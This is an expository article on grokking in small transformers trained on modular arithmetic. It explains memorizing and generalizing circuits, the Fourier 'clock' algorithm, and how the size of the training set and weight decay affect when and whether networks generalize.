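# How the size and composition of the training set decide between memorizing and generalizing circuits in grokking

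## What are memorizing and generalizing circuits in grokking?

In grokking, a neural network first gets nearly every training example right while still failing on examples outside the training set. After much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on the outside examples rises steeply too. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2021, in small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) trained on short arithmetic and algebra problems.

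Training accuracy has no room left to improve during the wait, but the way the network produces its answers changes. A network can answer its training examples correctly either by storing the answers or by computing the rule that produced them, and its training accuracy is the same either way. Researchers call an internal mechanism that turns a network's inputs into its outputs a circuit. A memorizing circuit works like a lookup table, so it is right on the training examples and mostly wrong elsewhere. A generalizing circuit computes the rule, so it is also right on examples that never appeared in training. One network can contain both at once, and the training data strongly influences which of them prevails.

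### The standard experiment

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 3 + 5 goes past the top and lands on 1. Much of the work on grokking uses a clock with 113 hours. Given two numbers a and b between 0 and 112, the network has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, written a + b mod 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, few enough to check every one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the task is appealing because the full table for a clock of p hours has p² entries, but a single operation generates them all. A flexible network can therefore fit a random part of the table without finding the operation.

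Each number enters the network as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that the numbers are quantities or that 5 is next to 6. The network has to learn any ordering or circular arrangement of the numbers during training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on the other 8,940 or so. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. In a similar run by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, and the model generalized well by step 6,000. The delay disappeared when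 Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the pairs or more.

Training keeps changing a network that makes no mistakes because the loss never reaches zero. For each input, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one per possible answer. A standard formula turns these into probabilities, with larger logits getting higher probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training pairs. If the right logit exceeds the other 112 by 10, the loss is about 0.005; if it exceeds them by 20, the loss is about 0.0000002. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gap between the right logit and the others, and the easiest way to do that is to make the weights larger.

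Weight decay pushes in the opposite direction by shrinking the weights a little at every step, which is roughly equivalent to penalizing the square of the parameter norm. The parameter norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Together, these two pressures favour a circuit that produces large logits with small weights, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

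### A lookup table and a clock

A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the 3,830 training pairs. For each pair, some combination of weights raises the logit of the right answer. The circuit still outputs something for a pair outside the training set, but there is no reason to expect it to be correct. Varma and colleagues point out that a memorizing circuit may give (a,b) and (b,a) the same answer automatically, or it may treat them as unrelated entries.

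The generalizing circuit is stranger. Nanda and colleagues took their trained transformer apart and found that it does addition by rotation:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles. The sine and cosine of w(a+b) follow from school trigonometry, for example cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The attention and neuron layers carry out the multiplications.
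3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for a handful of frequencies and sums the results. The sum is the logit of c, and the answer is the c with the largest sum.

One can do this by hand for 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock. At frequency 1, each hour is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. In the form the network uses, cos(154.3°)cos(257.1°) − sin(154.3°)sin(257.1°) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The first row of scores below gives the result for every candidate answer, and the other rows show what happens when more frequencies are added.

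| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 come close. Its lead over the runner-up is 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three, so the lead grows much faster than the number of frequencies. Each wave gives nearly as high a score to different wrong answers, and these scores cancel when the waves are added.

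Near-misses are much harder to separate from the right answer with 113 hours. A single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, and the network would have to multiply every score by about 6,500 to turn that small difference into a gap of 10 between logits. In an example from Nanda and colleagues' own network, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer. Their main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. Four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the set varied between networks.

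There is good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowers it by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the network does no useful work. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) provides independent support. It gives a formula for the weights of a simpler two-layer network that solves the task with cosine waves alone, and gradient descent found nearly the same weights.

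There may not be a single generalizing circuit, since the same algorithm seems to be implemented in different ways. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports experiments that changed the learning rule, the procedure that updates the weights. The resulting circuits ranged from concentrated to nearly fully distributed, but they used the same periodic computation. Distributing the computation over more frequencies can reduce the loss. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built predictors for addition on a 23-hour clock, keeping the budget at 128 neurons and varying only the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all eleven.

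*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the network's use of waves to the training data. If one fixes a, the answers for successive values of b are the numbers on the clock shifted by a. Waves are the patterns that a shift leaves unchanged except for their starting point, so when the initial weights are small, the main part of each training update splits into separate equations, one per frequency. The derivation is cleanest for the complete table and holds approximately for a random part of it. He and colleagues show that the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron tends to be the one with the largest and best-aligned component in the random initial weights.

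### Three phases of training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how the circuit had grown during training. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting every component of the logits except a constant and those at the key frequencies. It is low if the generalizing circuit alone can solve the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A lookup table should spread over all frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should barely affect it. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network has come to depend on the generalizing circuit even for pairs whose answers it once memorized.

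The two measures divide the main run into three phases.

During memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

During circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400), training loss and test loss appear flat. But the excluded loss rises, the restricted loss begins to fall, and the sum of the squared weights decreases as the network gradually replaces stored answers with computed ones.

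During **cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), test loss suddenly drops, and the weights shrink sharply as weight decay removes what is left of the lookup table.

Test accuracy jumps well after the circuit responsible for it has formed. Until cleanup, the lookup table keeps adding arbitrary logits on the test pairs, which outweigh the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the logits partway through training, the network's accuracy improved immediately. The phases came in the same order in all five runs with different random starts. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in each run, but the timing of the later phases varied.

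It is unclear how far this timeline applies to other set-ups. Both measures depend on frequencies read off the finished network, though Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. The role of weight decay is less settled. The networks Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure that discourages complicated solutions). Yet Gromov obtained grokking using plain gradient descent with squared error in place of cross-entropy and no explicit regularization, and the weights began to grow when generalization set in. A study by He and colleagues did use weight decay and also divides training into three stages. In their network, the parameter norm kept rising through the first stage of generalization and fell only in the last. A shrinking norm is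 therefore not a reliable sign that a generalizing circuit is forming.

### How to measure each circuit

To compare the two circuits, Varma and colleagues measure the strength of each from the complete list of 1,442,897 logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. The Fourier algorithm can only produce logits that are mixtures of 56 known patterns, the functions cos(w(a+b−c)) for the 56 frequencies w. They project the list onto these patterns to find the part that such a mixture can reproduce, then attribute that part to the generalizing circuit and the rest to the memorizing circuit.

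The method's weak point is that it does not define the memorizing circuit independently. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm behind memorization and so cannot isolate it directly. Instead, they assume that only two families of circuits matter and attribute to memorization whatever the generalizing circuit does not account for. They also warn that the measure probably overstates the generalizing circuit and understates the memorizing one, because both circuits raise the same logit on training pairs.

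The error can be large even for a pure lookup table, which does no trigonometry. Suppose the table gives the right answer a logit of 1 on each training pair and puts 0 everywhere else. If the training set holds 30% of all pairs, the projection still attributes a logit of about 0.3 for the right answer to the generalizing circuit, and at 60% it attributes about 0.6. This happens because a sample of correct answers already resembles the pattern that the rule produces. The error grows with the training set, which complicates any comparison between training sets of different sizes.

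A cleaner approach is to train networks that contain only one of the circuits. Varma and colleagues trained some networks on completely random labels. Such data has no rule to learn, so the networks can only fit it by memorizing, and the whole parameter norm is assigned to the memorizing circuit. To isolate the generalizing circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits lay in the 56 patterns. Using random labels avoids the problem of the remainder but assumes that storing random answers takes as much parameter norm as storing true ones. It may well take more. True answers are the same for (a,b) and (b,a), so when both are in the training set, a table that treats them as one entry needs only about half the entries, which isn't possible with independent random labels.

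He and colleagues provide one of the closest looks so far at memorization on true labels. They trained a two-layer network on 75% of the input pairs for addition modulo 23 and examined it once it fitted them all. It was also right on every test pair whose mirror image was in the training set, and wrong on all the others, so its test accuracy of around 70% involved no real generalization. This is expected, because the network first adds the representations of the two inputs and so cannot distinguish (a,b) from (b,a). More surprisingly, the weights of most neurons already leaned towards a single frequency, with noise at the others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. If it is typical, the memorizing network is partly built from the same Fourier components as the generalizing one, rather than being a separate lookup table.

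In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data with some deliberately wrong labels and found that memorization and generalization occupied largely different neurons. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it, so fitting those labels is a direct sign of memorization. The researchers scored each neuron by how closely its weights followed a single wave. When they removed the least wave-like neurons, the network fit fewer of the wrong labels and test accuracy stayed high. When they removed the most wave-like ones, test accuracy fell but the wrong labels stayed memorized.

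Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found the two circuits harder to separate. They kept only the dominant wave in every neuron and recovered nearly perfect test accuracy, even from networks trained with 80% wrong labels, while the discarded part largely retained the wrong answers. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, which suggests that individual neurons were both memorizing and generalizing. The two studies used different activation functions (the operation each neuron applies to its input) and different losses, which may explain the disagreement. Both, though, treat the memorizing part as whatever does not look like a wave, and nobody has yet reverse-engineered it as Nanda and colleagues did the Fourier algorithm.

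## How does the amount of training data affect whether and when a network generalizes?

The fewer examples a network trains on, the longer it takes to generalize, and with too few it has not generalized by the end of the experiment. Power, Burda and colleagues reported both effects in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer on about a dozen operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97, and varied the training fraction, the share of all possible input pairs used for training. The network usually had 100,000 training steps to generalize.

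To measure the time, Power and colleagues used a different kind of operation, in which the network had to work out which rearrangement of five objects results from doing one rearrangement after another. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so the full table has 14,400 entries. They raised the limit to 500,000 steps and recorded when test accuracy first reached 99%, taking the median over seven random starts. At training fractions of around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data (144 examples) increased this time by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% removes only a sixth of the examples but makes the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell. Within this range, less data delayed generalization, but final test accuracy was still 100%.

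The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Operations that give the same answer when x and y are swapped, such as x + y or x² + y², tended to need less data than similar operations that do not, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the architecture, since a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the order of its inputs. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. This makes sense because the network's inputs are arbitrary symbols, and division modulo a prime p is the same operation as subtraction modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. For x³ + xy² + y, the network memorized its training examples without generalizing, even when trained on 95% of the table, or about 8,900 examples.

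The observed threshold is the size of the smallest training set from which a given set-up generalizes within the training time allowed. Power and colleagues typically saw grokking when the training set was close to this size. Well above it, training and test accuracy rise almost together, so there is no grokking.

Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113, using different fractions of the possible pairs. With 10% or 20% of the pairs (about 1,280 or 2,550 examples), the networks had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30–50%, they grokked, and more data made them grok sooner. With 60% or more, they generalized immediately. The training loss fell at about the same rate in every case, so the amount of data had little effect on how quickly the networks memorized. All the networks that generalized used the Fourier algorithm, with between two and five key frequencies. On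 this task, the amount of data seems to determine whether and when a network generalizes, but not which general algorithm it uses.

### The threshold belongs to the set-up

The fraction and number of examples needed for modular addition both vary with the size of the clock, so the range of 20% to 30% of the table is not a general requirement. When Nanda and colleagues switched to a 53-hour clock and again trained on 30% of the pairs, the network did not generalize until they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. On a 401-hour clock, networks trained on 10% of the pairs failed, while those trained on 20% generalized immediately. That 10% is about 16,000 examples, four times the 3,830 that are enough on the 113-hour clock.

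Results differ just as much between studies that use the same modulus. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, because with larger fractions their networks generalized without the delay. All five of their transformers grokked, after 32,000 to 80,000 steps. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the same table for 150,000 epochs and found that 40% of the table was not enough for it to generalize, but 45% was. The two networks differed in depth and width, but the most likely reason for the different results is that Manir and Rupa used strong weight decay and Tian and colleagues used none. In the experiments on rearrangements, Power and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks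 trained with most other changes.

The training fraction needed for grokking can differ between implementations of the same task, even within one study. In *Exploring Grokking*, a student report, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) ran addition modulo 97 in Power and colleagues' original code and in a simplified version with a one-layer transformer. Test accuracy in the original began to rise only at a training fraction of about 40%, whereas the simplified version grokked at 30%.

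| Set-up for modular addition | Training allowed | Did not generalize at | Generalized at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: modulo 113, one layer, weight decay | 40,000 epochs | 20% | 30% |
| Hu and colleagues: modulo 97, simplified code | 25,000 epochs | 15% | 30% |
| Tian and colleagues: modulo 97, two layers, no weight decay | 150,000 epochs | 40% | 45% |
| Manir and Rupa: modulo 97, one layer, weight decay | 600,000 steps | not tested below 20% | 20% |

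The same training fraction can also cover more of the distinct problems for one network than for another. Manir and Rupa also trained a simpler network without attention, which, like the one He and colleagues studied, cannot tell (a,b) from (b,a). Before it grokked, its test accuracy stayed at about 19.9%. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The 19.9% is almost exactly the share of test pairs whose mirror image is in the training set, so it is what this network would score if it had only memorized the training pairs. Because each example also covers its mirror image, a random 20% of the pairs covers about 36% of the distinct problems.

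Whether a network counts as generalizing also depends on how long it is trained. In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and approached perfect test accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Under their usual limit of 100,000 steps, this run would have counted as a failure to generalize from 50% of the table. The two-layer version of Manir and Rupa's simpler network reached 99% test accuracy after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps in four runs, and did not reach it within 400,000 steps in a fifth. These runs used the same 20% of the table and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices.

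The data threshold for generalizing can change even when the examples and the time limit stay the same. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw no grokking on addition modulo 107 with 25% of the pairs or fewer. They then trained a network partly to match the answer probabilities of another network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The new network generalized from 20% of the pairs, whereas ordinary training on 20% had failed even after 30,000 steps.

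### How steeply the time rises

The largest attempt to put the relation into a formula is by Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. It covers 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers and no attention, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The training fraction was 30%, 50%, 70% or 97%, and Kataria also varied the width, the learning rate and the weight decay. If D is the training fraction and T is the first step at which test accuracy passes 95%, the best fit is

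T ∝ D^−2.04.

Doubling the data cuts the time by a factor of 2^2.04, or about four. The exponent was similar for the two tasks (−1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division).

Kataria concludes from the size of the exponent that data matter more than the other three factors. This is less clear because the factors varied over very different ranges. The training fraction could only rise about threefold, which by the formula makes generalization 11 times faster. Weight decay rose thirtyfold, which makes it nine times faster despite the smaller exponent (−0.64).

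The formula seems to clash with earlier reports. It implies that going from 30% to 25% of the data lengthens training by about 45% in total, whereas Power and colleagues found roughly that increase for every percentage point removed and described the rise as exponential. *Predator-Prey Model* (Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen, 2025) also reports an exponential dependence, for addition modulo 139. Varma and colleagues call the rise in Power and colleagues' data super-exponential, meaning that each further cut lengthens training by a larger percentage than the one before.

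The results are easier to reconcile when we compare the training fractions they cover. Power and colleagues' 40–50% increase in the time to generalize for each percentage point of data removed cannot hold over the whole range. If the increase were even 40% per point from 60% down to 30%, the time would grow about 24,000-fold. No run in that experiment lasted more than 500,000 steps, so the network would have to generalize from 60% of the data in about 20 steps, long before it could fit its training examples. The time must therefore depend much less on the amount of data at large fractions, where most of Kataria's measurements lie.

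A curve that shoots up at a threshold has this shape. If, for illustration, the time were proportional to 1/(D − 20%), halving the data from 80% to 40% would triple the time, halving it from 50% to 25% would multiply it by six, and halving it from 42% to 21% would multiply it by 22. The curve looks like a moderate power law far from the threshold, but close to it the rise is steeper than any fixed power. Real networks may behave similarly. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), which studies a simpler classification problem, argues that Power and colleagues' networks grok near a critical fraction, and that training is generally slow near such points.

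Kataria's fit may also make the curve look too flat, because it uses only the 297 runs that generalized. Another 59 failed to generalize within 150,000 steps, and 28 broke down numerically. If the slowest runs were more common at small fractions, leaving them out understates how much having little data delays generalization. When Kataria raised the required test accuracy from 85% to 99%, the number of runs that counted fell from 301 to 287 and the exponent weakened from −2.15 to −1.88, which hints at this effect. Kataria also fit a second model that includes the 59 unfinished runs, but reports only that its coefficients have the same signs, not that they have the same size.

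Four fractions spanning less than two doublings are also too few to tell a power law from other smooth curves. The formula is a useful summary for fractions between 30% and 97%, but I would not extend it to 20%, where some of these networks might never generalize.

### Why results near the threshold must be rates

Most of the thresholds above rest on a few runs per training fraction, which can be misleading, as Ootani (2026) shows in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*. The study uses a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. In the main task, the network computes ab + cd modulo M from four digits a, b, c and d. There are 10,000 possible inputs, and Ootani calls the share used for training the coverage. A run counts as a success if test accuracy reaches 70% at any point. The delay after memorization was short at this scale, so the study's thresholds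 are for generalizing rather than for grokking in the strict sense.

The change from failure to success was sharp. For M = 7, none of three runs succeeded at 5% coverage and all three did at 10%. For M = 10, none of five succeeded at 10%, three did at 20% and all five did at 40%. Replacing the formula with (a + b)(c + d) made little difference. With 2,000 training examples and ten runs per condition, every run succeeded for M = 8 with either formula, but for M = 10 only four succeeded with one formula and three with the other. Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on how many different answers the network has to tell apart.

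This looks like the opposite of Nanda and colleagues' result, in which a larger clock needed a smaller fraction. However, a larger clock in their experiments also has more possible inputs, whereas Ootani's inputs are always the digits 0 to 9. That allows another explanation. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. The 10,000 inputs therefore contain only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct problems, compared with 10,000 for M = 10, so the same coverage includes a larger share of them. Neither explanation accounts for the results on a task with three digits and 30% coverage, where all ten runs succeeded for M = 6 and none did for M = 5.

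Small samples were misleading even within this study. In a pilot with (a + b)(c + d) modulo 10, none of three runs succeeded at 20% coverage, but three of ten runs succeeded in the later test. If the true success rate is 30%, all three runs in such a pilot will fail about a third of the time.

Near the threshold, rounding differences too small to matter in most computations can decide the outcome of a run. Computers round every sum, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right, but 0.6 when 0.2 and 0.3 are added first. Changing the number of threads, or parallel streams of work on a processor, changes only this order. Ootani trained networks on a + b modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four, and the outcome flipped for 49 of the seeds. One network's best test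 accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%.

The number of networks that generalized hardly changed, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four, a difference well within chance. In a second test with stronger weight decay, switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number that generalized went from 86 to 85. Rounding thus affected which networks generalized but had no detectable effect on how many did.

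A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a certain amount of data is enough. It is more useful to report the share of seeds that generalize, along with the time limit and the accuracy that counts as success. Even ten seeds give only a rough estimate, since three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Comparisons between two conditions are more precise when both use the same seeds, as in Ootani's tests. Earlier, less careful comparisons in the same project suggested that running on a graphics processor cut the success rate from 95% to 45%, but this effect vanished once the seeds matched.

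Kataria's main sweep used one seed per configuration, so it is better evidence for a trend across hundreds of runs than for whether a particular configuration generalizes. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, the time to generalize typically varied by about 8%. But in one configuration, with 97% of the data, it varied by 68% and one of the five runs did not generalize.

### Observed threshold and critical dataset size

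The observed threshold is different from the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory, which is the number of training examples at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient, meaning they produce equally large logits for the same parameter norm. The critical size depends on the two circuits, not on training time. The theory predicts that a network trained on fewer examples than this will settle on memorization however long training lasts, while one trained on more will eventually generalize, though possibly long after the experiment ends.

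Singh and colleagues call 25% of all possible input pairs the critical data size and cite Varma and colleagues for it. But Varma and colleagues write that the critical size is much smaller than any dataset on which grokking had been demonstrated. For addition modulo 113, they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12–16% of the total, because this range lay slightly above their estimate of the critical size. Some of these networks stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized perfectly. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize on the same task even with 20% of the pairs, most likely because they trained for only 40,000 epochs.

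Weight decay is another way to distinguish the critical dataset size from the observed threshold. The theory predicts that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical dataset size, as long as it is above zero. It does affect the observed threshold, because stronger weight decay usually speeds up generalization, so more runs generalize within the time limit. With a 53-hour limit, 30% of the pairs was enough for the network to generalize at one weight decay strength but not at another.

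A network that fails to generalize from a small training set may therefore be below the critical dataset size, or it may simply need more training. The second explanation may apply to Singh and colleagues' result with the imitating network. They measured training time differently and used a different loss function, so the comparison is rough, but 20% of the table is probably above the critical size. If so, the trained network's help made generalization happen sooner, and ordinary training on the same examples might eventually have produced it too.

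## Why would more data favour the general algorithm?

In Varma and colleagues' explanation, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, whereas a circuit that computes the rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so once the training set is large enough, it favours the circuit that computes the rule, which can fit the data with smaller weights.

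### How training can replace one circuit with another

A network that already fits its training examples can still change, because many settings of its weights fit them. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) demonstrates this with a model that has three weights and one training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so any three weights that sum to 3 fit the example. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it, but they give 3 instead of 6 for 1 + 2 + 3. The weights (1, 1, 1) give the right answer for any three numbers, and they also have a smaller norm, since their squares sum to 3 instead of 9. Under weight decay, the model first reached a setting that fitted the example and then moved towards (1, 1, 1), along the path that reduced the norm fastest without losing the fit.

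In modular addition, the loss has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

Suppose a network contains both a lookup table and the Fourier algorithm, and each raises the correct logit by the same amount on every training pair. The cross-entropy then depends only on the sum of their contributions, while weight decay penalizes the norm of the weights. If the algorithm needs less norm than the table to add one more unit of logit, shifting part of the contribution from the table to the algorithm lowers the total loss. Test accuracy rises once the table is weak enough.

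The cross-entropy need not fall during this exchange, because the total loss also falls if the logits stay the same while the norm shrinks. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition with a 31-hour clock. Over a stretch of training they chose in advance, the cross-entropy varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% in every run. In a small transformer, the cross-entropy even rose as the network generalized. Their update rule is unusual in taking steps of fixed length, so these runs do not show that the total loss was falling.

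### What one more example costs

To see why the rule should be cheaper, Varma and colleagues consider adding a single example to the training set. If the network already answers it correctly, nothing has to change. If the network gets it wrong, it needs extra norm to correct the answer. On average, the new example cannot make the network more efficient. A more efficient solution would also have been better for the original training set, so training should have found it there. (This assumes that training finds the best solution available.)

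A generalizing circuit gets new examples right, so its efficiency should stay the same as the training set grows. A memorizing circuit gets nearly all of them wrong, so it should become less and less efficient.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the rule needs a squared norm of 1,000 to produce logits of a given size, and the lookup table needs 1 for each training example to produce logits of the same size. The last two columns give the weight decay penalty, (α/2) × squared norm, at two strengths.

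| Training examples | Squared norm of table | Squared norm of rule | Penalty at α = 0.001 (table / rule) | Penalty at α = 0.01 (table / rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 5 / 5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 / 0.5 | 10 / 5 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2 / 0.5 | 20 / 5 |

The critical dataset size in this example is 1,000. The table is more efficient than the rule below that size and less efficient above it. A task may have no critical size. Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small to make memorizing less efficient than generalizing. If even the most efficient circuit for computing x³ + xy² + y is inefficient, this may be why Power and colleagues' network never generalized on that formula from 95% of the possible examples.

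There is also a more general reason to expect a rule to need a smaller weight norm than a table. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision, and proves that the smallest squared norm that can compute a function, in units set by the precision, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. A program for modular addition is short, and its length does not depend on the training set. A table of unrelated answers modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits per answer, so its minimum squared norm should rise almost in proportion to the number of examples. However, the theorem does not cover the one-layer transformers used in grokking experiments, and it concerns the smallest possible norm, which training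 may never reach.

### Why the strength of weight decay should not matter

In the invented example, making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies both penalties by ten, so they still cross at 1,000 examples. This is why Varma and colleagues expect the crossing point not to depend on the strength of weight decay.

Stronger weight decay also shrinks the network's logits, so the prediction that the critical size stays the same holds only if both circuits' norms then fall by the same proportion. Varma and colleagues assume this in their model, though they note that the relationship between norm and logits can differ between circuits. Suppose instead that the table's squared norm is proportional to its logits, while the rule's is proportional to its logits raised to the power 2/3. Halving the logits would then reduce the table's squared norm to 50% and the rule's only to 63%, and the critical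 size would rise from 1,000 to 1,260.

In practice, any such shift is probably small. These experiments use AdamW, an optimizer (the program that updates the weights) that divides each gradient by a running measure of its size plus a small constant ε. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that a network trained with AdamW settles roughly where it would under a squared-norm penalty of strength ελ, where λ is the weight decay setting. Because gradients shrink exponentially as the logits grow, the correct logit's lead over the others combined settles near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. By the same reasoning, raising λ tenfold should lower this lead by only about 2.3, which would move the critical size in the example above by about 5%.

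### A simulation with two circuits

Explaining the delay in grokking takes more than efficiency. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough to produce it: the network has both a generalizing and a memorizing circuit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly. They checked this with a simulation that included only these three conditions.

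The simulation has 113 possible answers and two ready-made circuits. The rule adds w_G to the logit of the right answer on every input. The table adds w_M to the right answer on training inputs and to a wrong answer on test inputs. All other logits are zero, so the cross-entropies are

training: −log[e^(w_G + w_M) / (112 + e^(w_G + w_M))]

test: −log[e^(w_G) / (111 + e^(w_G) + e^(w_M))]

At a weight of 1, the rule has norm P_G and the table has norm P_M. At any other weight w, these norms are multiplied by w^(1/κ), where κ is 1.2 in the simulation. The training loss penalizes the squares of both norms, with α = 0.005, and gradient descent adjusts the weights at a learning rate of 0.01.

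Varma and colleagues controlled the speed of learning by making each weight the product of two factors. The first factor starts at zero, and its gradient is proportional to the second, so learning is slow when the second factor is small. In the main version, the second factor starts at 1 for the table and 0.005 for the rule. After one step, the table's weight is about 0.01 and the rule's is about 0.00000025, which is 40,000 times smaller.

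| Version | P_G and P_M | Starting second factor, rule and table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | The rule grows noticeably only by step 2,500, then replaces the table. Test loss falls late and total norm falls. |
| Rule less efficient | 4 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | The rule never grows, and test loss stays high. |
| Equal speeds | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss, so there is no grokking. |

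Varma and colleagues did not simulate a version without a generalizing circuit, but in such a version nothing could raise the right logit on test inputs. The version with equal speeds has the same best solution as the main one, because the starting factors affect only how fast the weights grow. In this model, therefore, efficiency determines which circuit comes to dominate, and the difference in speed produces the delay.

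The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient, but not that real networks have them. It also can't explain the effect of more data, because it doesn't include the number of training examples. The table has twice the norm of the rule regardless of how many examples there are.

Real circuits also change in ways that these ready-made ones cannot. In one transformer that Varma and colleagues studied, the logits from both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. Both circuits must therefore have become more efficient during training, perhaps as the network shed weights it did not need. Varma and colleagues do not explain why real networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly.

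### When both circuits survive

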